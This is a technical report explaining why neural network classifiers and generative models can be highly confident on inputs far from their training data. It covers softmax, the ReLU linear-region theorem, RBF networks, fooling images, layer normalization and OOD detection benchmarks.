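# Confident predictions far from the training data in neural networks

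## What do confidence and likelihood measure?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure fits to a set of examples. Once trained, it returns an output for any input of the right size, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. Researchers call an input *in-distribution* when it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different one. Networks make more errors on OOD inputs, and often nothing in the output indicates the error. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that returns a confident diagnosis for a difficult case when it should flag the case for a human.

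A *classifier* takes an input, usually an image, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A *generative model*, as this report uses the term, takes an image and returns a probability density, a measure of how much probability the model places around that image. Both numbers can rise on unfamiliar inputs, though many researchers hoped that one or the other would drop and so serve as a warning. A classifier built from ReLU units, a common building block, becomes almost fully confident along almost any direction away from its training points. A generative model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles can give photographs of house numbers a higher density than its own training images. How surprising either result is depends on what the two numbers measure.

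### Softmax confidence

Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and truck. For each image its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a *logit*. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

- cat: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7 ≈ 0.84
- dog: e² / 64.7 = 7.4 / 64.7 ≈ 0.11
- truck: e¹ / 64.7 = 2.7 / 64.7 ≈ 0.04

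If a classifier's logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives the first class the largest probability, 0.84, which is the classifier's *confidence*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three leaves the confidence unchanged. Doubling them raises it to 0.98, and tripling them raises it to 0.997. Anything that spreads the logits apart therefore raises confidence, whether or not it reflects evidence about the class. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed many high-confidence errors to the fast growth of the exponential function in softmax, which turns small changes in the logits into large changes in the probabilities.

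The three probabilities sum to one for every possible image, so softmax leaves no probability for "none of these". The 0.84 is the model's probability that the image shows a cat, *given* that it shows a cat, a dog or a truck. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence, although it looks like neither animal.

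Even a perfect classifier can be very confident about an input that neither class is likely to produce. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that each produces a single measurement x with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, centred at −1 for class A and at +1 for class B. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of B over A as 2x. At x = 1 the probability of B is 0.88. At x = 10 it is 0.999999998, although the density of class B there is only about 10⁻¹⁸ and neither class would produce such a value in practice. This probability is correct if the measurement came from one of the two classes, but the calculation assumes that it did and doesn't test the assumption.

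### Density and bits per dimension

A density concerns the input itself and involves no list of classes, so it seems better suited to the task. But it measures probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed one. A uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.1, for example, has density 10 throughout. To get a probability, one must integrate the density over a region, as Nalisnick and colleagues stress in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), the paper that made the house-number result widely known. The density also depends on the units. If an image has n pixel values, dividing each by 256 multiplies the density by 256ⁿ, though the picture is the same.

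Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a continuous density can reach arbitrarily high values, even on test images, by putting ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every pixel value before evaluating the density. The noisy versions of an image fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the integral of the density over that cube is a probability for the original image. By Jensen's inequality, the average log-density over the noise is at most the logarithm of this probability, so training on noisy images raises a lower bound on that logarithm.

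Researchers usually report the result in *bits per dimension*:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D,

where p(x) is the density and D is the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, D is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, the divisor in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Lower means more likely. The unit comes from data compression: with the noise added as above, the score is, on average, an upper bound on the bits per value that a code built from the model needs to store the image exactly. A model that treats all 256 values of every pixel as equally probable scores 8. A score of 3.5 corresponds to 10,752 bits for the whole image, against 24,576 bits uncompressed. Division by D makes gaps look small, and it is worth remembering that a difference of one bit per dimension between two such images means that their densities differ by a factor of 2³⁰⁷².

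Following common usage, *likelihood* will mean the density that a generative model assigns to an input, even when the input is nothing like the training data. Three families of model supply the likelihoods in what follows:

- A *PixelCNN* goes through the image in a fixed order, predicts a distribution for each pixel value from the values before it, and multiplies the resulting probabilities.
- A *normalizing flow* is an invertible network that maps an image to a vector of the same size with a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is the Gaussian density of that vector times the factor by which the map locally expands volume.
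- A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) generates images from a shorter random code. Its exact likelihood would require an integral over all codes, so researchers work with an approximation.

Nalisnick and colleagues concentrated on flows because flows give the likelihood exactly and in a form open to mathematical analysis.

### Three meanings of "far from the training data"

"Far from the training data" can mean distant in input space, low in density under the true distribution, or different in content. People often switch between these meanings without noticing, but an input can be far from the training data in one sense and close to it in another.

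Two images can be far apart in pixel distance even though they look almost the same to a person. Theis and colleagues cut a 28 × 28 window from each of 50,000 training photographs, moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and looked for the training window with the smallest Euclidean distance to the shifted one. In their examples, a shift of two pixels was enough to make a picture of something else the nearest neighbour, although a person would hardly notice the change. Conversely, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that some inputs differ little from the rest in raw pixels but a great deal in the features that a trained network computes.

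The standard example of high density far from the training data is a Gaussian in many dimensions. If it has 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie close to a sphere of radius √3072 ≈ 55. A large training set drawn from this distribution would therefore leave a huge empty ball around the point of highest density. Two samples are typically about 78 apart, so even ordinary samples have no close neighbours. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, conclude that a lack of samples in a region does not imply a low density there. The inference is easy to make because it mostly holds in one or two dimensions.

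An input can also have a very low density and still come from the training distribution. A photograph of a cat under purple stage lighting might be extremely rare in a collection of animal pictures, but it still shows a cat. Li and colleagues therefore separate such outliers from OOD inputs, which they further divide by content. In a *semantic shift*, the input's class is not one of the classifier's classes, like the airplane above. A *covariate shift* changes the appearance but keeps the class, as when cartoons of cats replace photographs of cats. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that loose use of the term can lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

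### The image sets and the two measures of success

In nearly all the experiments, researchers train a network on one collection of images, then check whether some score distinguishes new images in that collection from images in another. Seven collections appear repeatedly.

| Set | What the images show | Values per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 = 784 |
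| FashionMNIST | items of clothing, greyscale | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles in 10 classes, colour | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs in 100 classes, colour | 3,072 |
| SVHN | house numbers photographed from the street, colour | 3,072 |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities, colour | depends on resizing |
| ImageNet | objects and animals, usually in 1,000 classes, colour | depends on resizing |

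The most discussed pair of datasets is CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Their images have very different content, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that the average pixel values of SVHN all fall within the range of the CIFAR-10 averages.

Two figures summarise how well a score separates in-distribution images from OOD images. *AUROC* is the probability that a random in-distribution image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image. *FPR@95* is the share of OOD images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the in-distribution images. Suppose the score is confidence, and of 20 in-distribution images ten get 0.99, nine get 0.90 and one gets 0.60. Four OOD images get 0.95, 0.92, 0.70 and 0.50. That makes 80 pairs. The ten images at 0.99 score higher than all four OOD images (40 pairs), the nine at 0.90 score higher than two each (18 pairs), and the one at 0.60 scores higher than only the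 OOD image at 0.50 (1 pair). The AUROC is 59/80, or about 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Accepting 19 of the 20 in-distribution images requires a threshold of 0.90, which also accepts two of the four OOD images, so FPR@95 is 50%.

Both figures depend only on the order of the scores, so squeezing all the scores above into the range from 0.98 to 1 without reordering them would change neither figure. The figures also don't account for how rare novel inputs are. If one image in a thousand were novel, the detector in this example would reject about 100 familiar images for every novel one it caught. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended also measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because AUROC doesn't reflect such imbalances.

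Each AUROC applies only to the pair of datasets it was computed on. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without some assumption about which other distributions matter.

### Low density and low confidence as warnings

The older of the two hopes goes back to Bishop (1994). In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, he identified novel inputs as an important source of error for networks in industrial use, and he tested a procedure for measuring novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The rule is to fit a density p to the training inputs, choose a threshold λ, and treat any input x with p(x) ≤ λ as novel, because a network has probably had few examples to learn from where the density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020),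 in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, note that λ can be set so that the accepted region holds, say, 95% of the probability.

Zhang and Wischik trace the rule to a comparison between two hypotheses. Either x came from the training distribution, with density p(x), or it came from some other distribution, for which Bishop proposed a constant density c. The best test compares the ratio p(x)/c with a threshold, and since c is the same for every input, this is equivalent to a threshold on p(x) alone. So the rule is optimal if novel inputs are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs. That may be a fair description of inputs from a faulty sensor in a pipeline, but it describes SVHN poorly, because SVHN images fill a tiny and highly structured part of the space of all 32 × 32 colour images.

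Hendrycks and Gimpel tested confidence, which has less theory behind it than likelihood does. They measured how well the maximum softmax probability (the confidence, as defined above) of ordinary trained classifiers separated test images from images of other kinds. Their CIFAR classifiers were wide residual networks, and their MNIST classifier was a small fully connected network with three layers.

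| Trained on | Tested against | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes (SUN) | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes (SUN) | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| MNIST | handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST | printed characters (notMNIST) | 0.85 | 92% |
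| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |

In the last two columns, the confidences on noise are far too high to take at face value, but the AUROC values are mostly high too, because real digits and photographs tended to get even higher confidences. The digit classifier was on average 91% confident about random noise, and the CIFAR-100 classifier was 77% confident, when an even spread over its classes would give 1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax probability is misleading as a direct statement of confidence but often useful for ranking inputs. The ranking was weaker when the unfamiliar data was closer to the training data. For a network that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC against sentences from weblogs was only 0.61, and the mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

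They offered the method as a baseline, and many more elaborate scores followed. It has held up better than baselines usually do. Li and colleagues described it in 2025 as highly competitive on the standard benchmarks, although they reject the whole approach on principle.

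## Why does a ReLU classifier grow more confident with distance?

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a ReLU classifier approaches full confidence along almost any straight line that leads away from its training data. The proof uses only the form of the network, with no assumptions about the training data or procedure, so more data or longer training can't be relied on to remove the effect.

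### Finitely many linear pieces

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number t, and outputs max(0, t). So the unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with output t. Suppose we know which units are on for a given input. Each layer then only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, and a chain of such steps collapses into a single one:

f(x) = Vx + a.

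Here x is the input vector, f(x) is the list of logits, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a vector of constants. For a network with one hidden layer, V = W₂SW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers and S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

All inputs with the same on/off pattern share the same V and a, and together they form a *linear region*. Given the pattern in the earlier layers, a unit is on when x satisfies a linear inequality. The region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite, which is enough for the proof. Hein and colleagues note that the same description covers convolutional and residual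 layers, skip connections, average and max pooling, and the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero when t is negative.

### What happens along a ray

For any input x other than the origin, the points αx trace a ray from the origin as α grows. Each region is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, a single V and a single a give the logits.

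In that last region, the logit of class k at αx is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V and ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is its inner product with x. The gap between the logits of two classes k and l is

α⟨vₖ − vₗ, x⟩ + aₖ − aₗ.

Let k be the class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩. If no other class ties with it, the gap to every other class grows linearly with α. The softmax probability of class k is

1 / (1 + the sum over l ≠ k of e^(−gap between k and l)),

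and every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to one. It gets there quickly, since a linear increase in the gap is an exponential decrease in the odds of the other classes.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) proved the converse, that confidence can tend to one only if the logit gap to every other class grows without bound. A classifier with bounded gaps therefore can't have confidence that tends to one, though it may still be very confident. A gap of 6.9 is enough for 99.9% confidence with two classes, as is a gap of 9.1 with ten classes if the other nine have equal logits.

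The same argument works for a ray that starts at any other point, such as a training image, because moving the origin changes only the constants in the first layer. Since the training set is finite, any ray eventually gets arbitrarily far from all of it.

### A classifier with one input

Take a classifier with one input x and two classes, A and B. Let the logit of A be 0 and the logit of B be

g(x) = relu(x) − 0.5 relu(x − 2),

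where relu(t) = max(0, t). The logit gap is then g(x) itself. The network has three linear regions. For x below 0 the gap is 0, between 0 and 2 it is x, and above 2 it is 0.5x + 1.

| x | Logit gap | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.99998 |

If all the training data lay between x = 0 and x = 2, the classifier would be much more confident at x = 20 than at any training point. The slope halves at x = 2, which slows the rise but doesn't stop it.

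If the 0.5 is changed to 1.5, the gap above x = 2 becomes 3 − 0.5x, and confidence at first falls with distance, to 0.731 at x = 4 and 0.5 at x = 6. It then rises again in favour of the other class, reaching 0.999 at x = 20. A plot that stopped at x = 6 would miss this rise and wrongly suggest that confidence keeps falling with distance. The theorem only describes the limit, so confidence can fall and the predicted class can change before the limit is reached.

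Rising confidence is sometimes correct. For the two normal distributions in the previous section, the correct log-odds were 2x, which also grow linearly forever, and a ReLU classifier could match them exactly. The problem is that it extrapolates linearly even when the true log-odds are not linear.

### The exceptions

The theorem assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. In the example, V has two rows with one entry each. Both entries are 0 for all x below 0, so the rows are identical, the gap is constant and confidence stays at 0.5. Identical rows don't guarantee low confidence, though. If the 0.5 in the formula were 1, the rows would also be identical for all x above 2, where the gap would be constant at 2 and confidence would stay at 0.881.

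Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and say that a violation is hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. They don't prove this, but it is plausible. The left half of the example is flat because every hidden unit is off there. In a network with 100 first-layer units whose random weights are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance that all these units are off far out in a given direction is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because two identical rows don't affect the argument if a third class has the largest logit. One might exploit the exception by training a network to have identical rows in all its outer regions, but Hein and colleagues leave open how to do this.

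The words "almost any" also exclude directions that produce ties. Even when all rows differ, two classes can tie for the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ if x is perpendicular to the difference between their rows. The gap between their logits then stays constant along that direction, so neither class's probability approaches 1. These directions lie on finitely many hyperplanes, which have zero volume, so a direction drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of lying on one.

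With two inputs and two classes, the points in an outer region with confidence below, say, 90% form a strip of constant width around the decision boundary. The strip may extend to infinity, but the circumference of a circle around the data grows in proportion to its radius r, so the share of the circle inside the strip shrinks like 1/r. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, found this pattern in classifiers trained on two interlocking half-moons of points. Confidence was nearly constant over large open areas, but small movements still changed it along the decision boundaries.

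### How far is far?

The theorem shows that the last region exists but not where it starts. With 2ᴺ possible patterns, a ray could in principle cross an enormous number of regions before reaching it. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained fully connected ReLU networks to predict numbers rather than classes, then fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays outside the training range. The coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect linear fit, was always above 0.99, so the networks became nearly linear almost as soon as the rays left the training data.

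Xu and colleagues also proved that, at distance t along a ray, the slope differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks like 1/t. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, in the limit of infinite width and infinitesimal training steps, but they found the same behaviour in experiments at various depths and widths. Neither the proof nor the experiments deal directly with classifiers, which usually have a different loss. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that the argument from linear regions describes what a ReLU network can represent, while Xu and colleagues describe what gradient descent finds.

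In many applications only some of the inputs can grow. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. Inputs that stay fixed add only a constant to the first layer, so one can treat the network as a smaller one that takes only the growing inputs. Ulmer and Cinà had proved the version with a single growing input, assuming that the column of V for that input has no zeros and no two equal entries. Hoffmann and Klein assume only that the full rows differ, which isn't quite enough, because if two rows differ only in the columns of the fixed inputs, the gap between those classes never grows.

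Hoffmann and Klein trained a ReLU classifier on brain scans from 2005 to 2008 to assign patients to one of three stages (normal, mildly impaired, Alzheimer's disease). The classifier also received the date of each scan, which was the input that grew. They measured the expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. It was 0.10 on test scans from the training period, 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022, and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025.

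On the 2016–2022 scans, the classifier was usually wrong and much too confident, but still some way from the certainty in the theorem's limit. Its macro-F1 score, an average of accuracy-like scores over the three classes, fell from 49% to 6%. With three classes, a macro-F1 of 6% implies that at most 18% of the predictions were correct, and since the calibration error was 0.52, the average confidence can't have been above about 70%. The later test sets were small, with 92 and 11 scans, and the patients had aged, so the date was not the only input that had changed.

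### Temperature and rejection

A common way to make a classifier less confident is to divide all its logits by a constant T, called the *temperature*, before applying softmax. This also divides every gap between logits by T, but a gap that grows linearly still does so after the division. With T = 10, the classifier in the one-dimensional example has a confidence of only 0.75 at x = 20. At x = 118 its confidence is 0.998, the value it had at x = 10 without the temperature, and at x = 218 it is back to 0.99998. At x = 2, next to the data, confidence has dropped from 0.881 to 0.55. With two classes, temperature doesn't change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so it can't improve an AUROC based on confidence.

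For temperature scaling to work in every direction, the temperature T would have to grow with distance at least as fast as the gaps between logits do. Something else would then have to measure that distance, and it would be what detects inputs far from the training data.

A *reject option* withholds a classifier's prediction when its confidence is below a threshold. For any threshold below one, the theorem implies that along almost any ray there is a point beyond which the classifier accepts every input. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier in the example rejects every input below about 2.4, including all the training data between 0 and 2, and accepts every input above that.

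Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs, but this goes further than the theorem. The logit gaps grow without bound, so they eventually exceed every gap in the training set, and a rule that rejected inputs with unusually *large* gaps would catch these inputs. Such a rule would be of little use against an unfamiliar photograph whose gaps are in the normal range.

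Ulmer and Cinà examined other uncertainty scores, including some that combine several networks, for example in an *ensemble*, which averages the probabilities of separately trained networks. They proved that confidence, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the averaged probabilities and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about the right model that comes from limited data) all approach fixed values as one input grows. They conclude that such scores can't reliably detect OOD inputs.

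For a single network, the fixed value is certainty, so the conclusion follows for large inputs. For an ensemble, it doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because the average also depends on whether the networks disagree far from the data, which the theorem doesn't determine. If three of five networks become certain of class A and the other two of class B, the average probability of class A settles at 0.6, which is low enough for a reject option to work. If all five become certain of class A, it settles at 1. In the half-moon experiments, an ensemble trained to be diverse had much smaller areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one.

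### A network that becomes less confident with distance

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with an older type, the *radial basis function* (RBF) network. Its logit for class k is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training point xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²).

The weights αₖₗ are learned, and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too. Softmax then gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

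The paper's second theorem gives a distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the bumps, and let α (no longer the scaling factor) be the largest such total. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

then every class probability is within ε of 1/K.

No centre is closer to x than r, so each bump is at most exp(−γr²) at x. The gap between any two logits is therefore at most α exp(−γr²), which is at most log(1 + Kε) by the condition on r. Exponentiating this bound shows that no class is more than 1 + Kε times as probable as another. Every probability therefore lies between 1/(K(1 + Kε)) and (1 + Kε)/K, and both bounds are within ε of 1/K.

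With ten classes, γ = 1, α = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.6, and every probability beyond it lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Raising α to 10,000 increases the distance only to 3.4, because the bumps shrink so fast with distance that even very large weights make little difference. Halving γ, which widens the bumps, multiplies the required distance by √2.

The two kinds of network behave differently because an RBF unit responds only near its centre, whereas a ReLU unit responds on one whole side of a hyperplane, and more strongly the further the input is from the hyperplane. However, the RBF theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will classify images well. The theorem uses Euclidean distance between pixel values, which can be large for two pictures that look alike, as the shifted photographs in the previous section showed. Hein and colleagues describe getting a similar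 guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Scaling up random noise

Hein and colleagues applied the construction from their proof to trained image classifiers to see how far an input must be scaled before the classifiers become nearly certain. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and a residual network for each of the other datasets. They generated noise images with every pixel value drawn uniformly from the valid range, 0 to 1, and found the smallest multiplier of at least 1 that gave 99.9% confidence for each image. Then they clipped the multiplied images by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. The figures below are for normally trained networks, with 10,000 trials for each median.

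| Trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Moderate scaling typically produces high confidence. For the digit classifier, making the noise 1.5 times as bright was typically enough, and none of the median scaling factors was above 30. Hein and colleagues report that scaling could always produce high confidence, even in networks they had specially trained to be unconfident on noise.

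The experiment covers only a narrow set of directions, though. Noise of this kind has no negative values, and in thousands of dimensions nearly all such images lie at about 30° to the direction of an all-white image. The trials therefore provide little evidence about the "almost any" in the theorem, which also includes directions in which some pixel values become negative.

The last column needs even more care, because the clipped images don't lie far out on a ray and the theorem doesn't apply to them. They also no longer look much like noise. At a factor of 8.1, every value above 0.12 is clipped to the maximum, which affects about 88% of the values in the image. At 28.1, about 96% are clipped. The SVHN classifier's inputs were therefore mostly pictures that were almost completely white, and its 99.9% is closer to one observation repeated many times than to thousands of separate ones. The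 MNIST result is less extreme, because at a factor of 1.5 only a third of the pixels reach the maximum and the rest still vary. These images show that near-certain predictions on meaningless inputs also occur within the valid pixel range, where the theorem gives no guarantee either way.

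## Does this happen with real inputs and other architectures?

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. After the usual rescaling, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so a photograph whose brightest value is 0.8 can be scaled by at most 1.25, and one with a pure white pixel can't be scaled up at all. High confidence on an ordinary image file therefore needs further explanation.

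Scaling does affect confidence at this range. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) gives the confidence of VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, on one ImageNet picture at three brightness levels. It was 0.879 when every pixel value was multiplied by 0.7, 0.925 for the original and 0.969 at a factor of 1.3, so the odds in favour of the predicted class rose from about 7 to 1 to about 31 to 1. The paper's conclusion that a larger input always gets higher confidence is true only for scaled copies of one image, and only in a network without constant terms, where all the logits scale with the input. With constant terms, confidence can also fall for a while as the input is scaled up, as it did in one of the one-input classifiers above.

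### Fooling images

The best-known confident errors inside the box of valid pixel values come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried to evolve recognisable pictures, using a trained classifier to score them, but mostly got unrecognisable ones that the classifier labelled with very high confidence. They called these *fooling images*.

Their algorithm keeps one image per class, the one with the highest probability for that class so far. At each step it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the stored image for any class where it gets a higher probability. In the *direct* version, a mutation changes individual pixel values, starting from random noise. In the *indirect* version, a small evolving network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric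 and repeating patterns.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet (MNIST) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The direct images look like television static. On ImageNet they mostly failed to reach high confidence, though 45 of the 1,000 classes got an image with at least 99%. Nguyen and colleagues also used *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly changes all the pixels in the direction that raises one class's probability. The resulting images also reached 99.99% confidence.

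These searches prove that such images exist, but they don't measure how often a classifier would be given one, because the algorithm keeps only images that raise confidence. Many of the images also fool only one network. When two copies of AlexNet differed only in their random starting weights, the second copy gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved on the first, but both were more than 99% confident of that label for only 6% of the images. Averaging several networks made the search harder, but evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes against the average of three different architectures.

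Nguyen and colleagues then added the fooling images to the training set as an extra class and retrained the network. On MNIST this didn't help. Even after 15 rounds, evolution still produced new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet one round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that a network can learn to tell the evolved patterns from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits.

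Their explanation is that a classifier only has to divide the input space, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. The classifier can assign high confidence to an image deep inside such a region even if the image doesn't resemble any real example. They expected a generative model to be harder to fool, since it could give such an image a low probability density, but no generative model at the time could handle ImageNet well enough to test this.

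### Activations that saturate

The theorem also depends on the ReLU, which keeps growing with its input. An older activation function, *tanh*, rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out. Along a ray αx, a first-layer tanh unit with weights w and constant b outputs tanh(α⟨w, x⟩ + b). As α grows, this tends to 1 if ⟨w, x⟩ is positive and to −1 if it is negative, so the first layer's outputs approach fixed values. The later layers compute a continuous function of those values, so the logits also approach fixed values, and the confidence approaches a limit below 1.

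This value can still be very close to 1. If the last hidden layer has 100 tanh units and the weights of two classes differ by 0.1 at each unit, the gap between their logits can reach 10. With only two classes, that gap gives a confidence of 0.99995. The limit also depends only on the signs of the inner products ⟨w, x⟩, so inputs approach the same prediction along all directions with the same signs.

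GELU and Swish, two smoother variants of the ReLU, don't saturate in this way. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) point out in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that both behave almost like a ReLU when their inputs are large.

### Layer normalization

*Layer normalization* takes the list of values a layer computes for one input, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Multiplying the whole list by 10 multiplies its mean and standard deviation by 10, so the normalized list stays the same.

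Suppose a ReLU network feeds into such a layer. Far out on a ray, the layer's inputs have the form αu + c, with u and c fixed. Dividing them all by α doesn't affect the normalized result, so the output is the same as it would be for u + c/α, which tends to u as α grows. If the entries of u are not all equal, the output therefore approaches the normalized version of u, and the logits level off.

For example, suppose the three values are x, 1 and 0. After normalization, the first value is 1.22 at x = 2, 1.41 at x = 10 and still 1.41 at x = 100. The learned weights determine how large the logit gap between two classes is relative to this number. If the gap equals the number, confidence levels off at 0.80. If it is five times the number, confidence levels off at 0.999.

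Rashid and colleagues state that, in general, the outputs of layers after a layer normalization stay bounded, so confidence can't tend to one. They add that batch normalization gives no such protection. At test time, it uses means and standard deviations from the training data, so it scales and shifts every input by the same amounts, and a larger input still gives a larger output.

Judging from the architecture, the logits of a common type of image transformer should approach constants as the image is scaled up. This type cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a vector, to which a series of blocks then adds updates. Each block normalizes the vectors before computing its update, and a final normalization comes just before the logits. Scaling up the image makes the patch vectors longer, but the updates stay bounded because the blocks compute them from normalized vectors. Each block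 adds its update to the unnormalized vectors, so their scale persists until the final normalization removes it. The question hardly arises for language models, because their input is a sequence of items from a finite vocabulary, which can't be scaled up.

Ziomek and colleagues proved a stronger result for fully connected networks that predict a number. In the limit of infinite width, after training to convergence, one layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the average output over random starting weights within a finite bound for all inputs. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit. They then trained networks with two layers of 128 units on points from a sine curve, a line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the predictions of the plain ReLU networks continued in a straight line, while those of the networks with a normalization layer soon flattened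 out.

Their bound depends on the training data, and no single bound covers every network that fits the data, because they show that weights can be chosen to fit the training set perfectly and still produce an arbitrarily large output on some input. The bound also limits the size of a predicted number, and a similar bound for a classifier would only keep its confidence from approaching one.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

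Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report nearly the opposite of the ReLU theorem in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often approach the best constant prediction, which is the one that would give the lowest average training loss if the network made it for every input. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, so a classifier becomes less confident as it approaches this prediction.

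| Trained on | Less familiar test inputs |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | the same kinds of image with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes |
| OfficeHome (product pictures) | clip art, paintings and photographs |
| BREEDS (two sets) | the same broad classes, but other subclasses |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users |
| SkinLesionPixels | skin images from patients in other countries |
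| UTKFace (predicting age) | blurred faces |

Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by training a simple model to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The score is the model's average certainty, which runs from 0.5, when it can't tell the two sets apart, to 1. They compared this score with the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant. Across these datasets, the distance tended to shrink as the score rose, both for convolutional networks on images and for a transformer, DistilBERT, on text.

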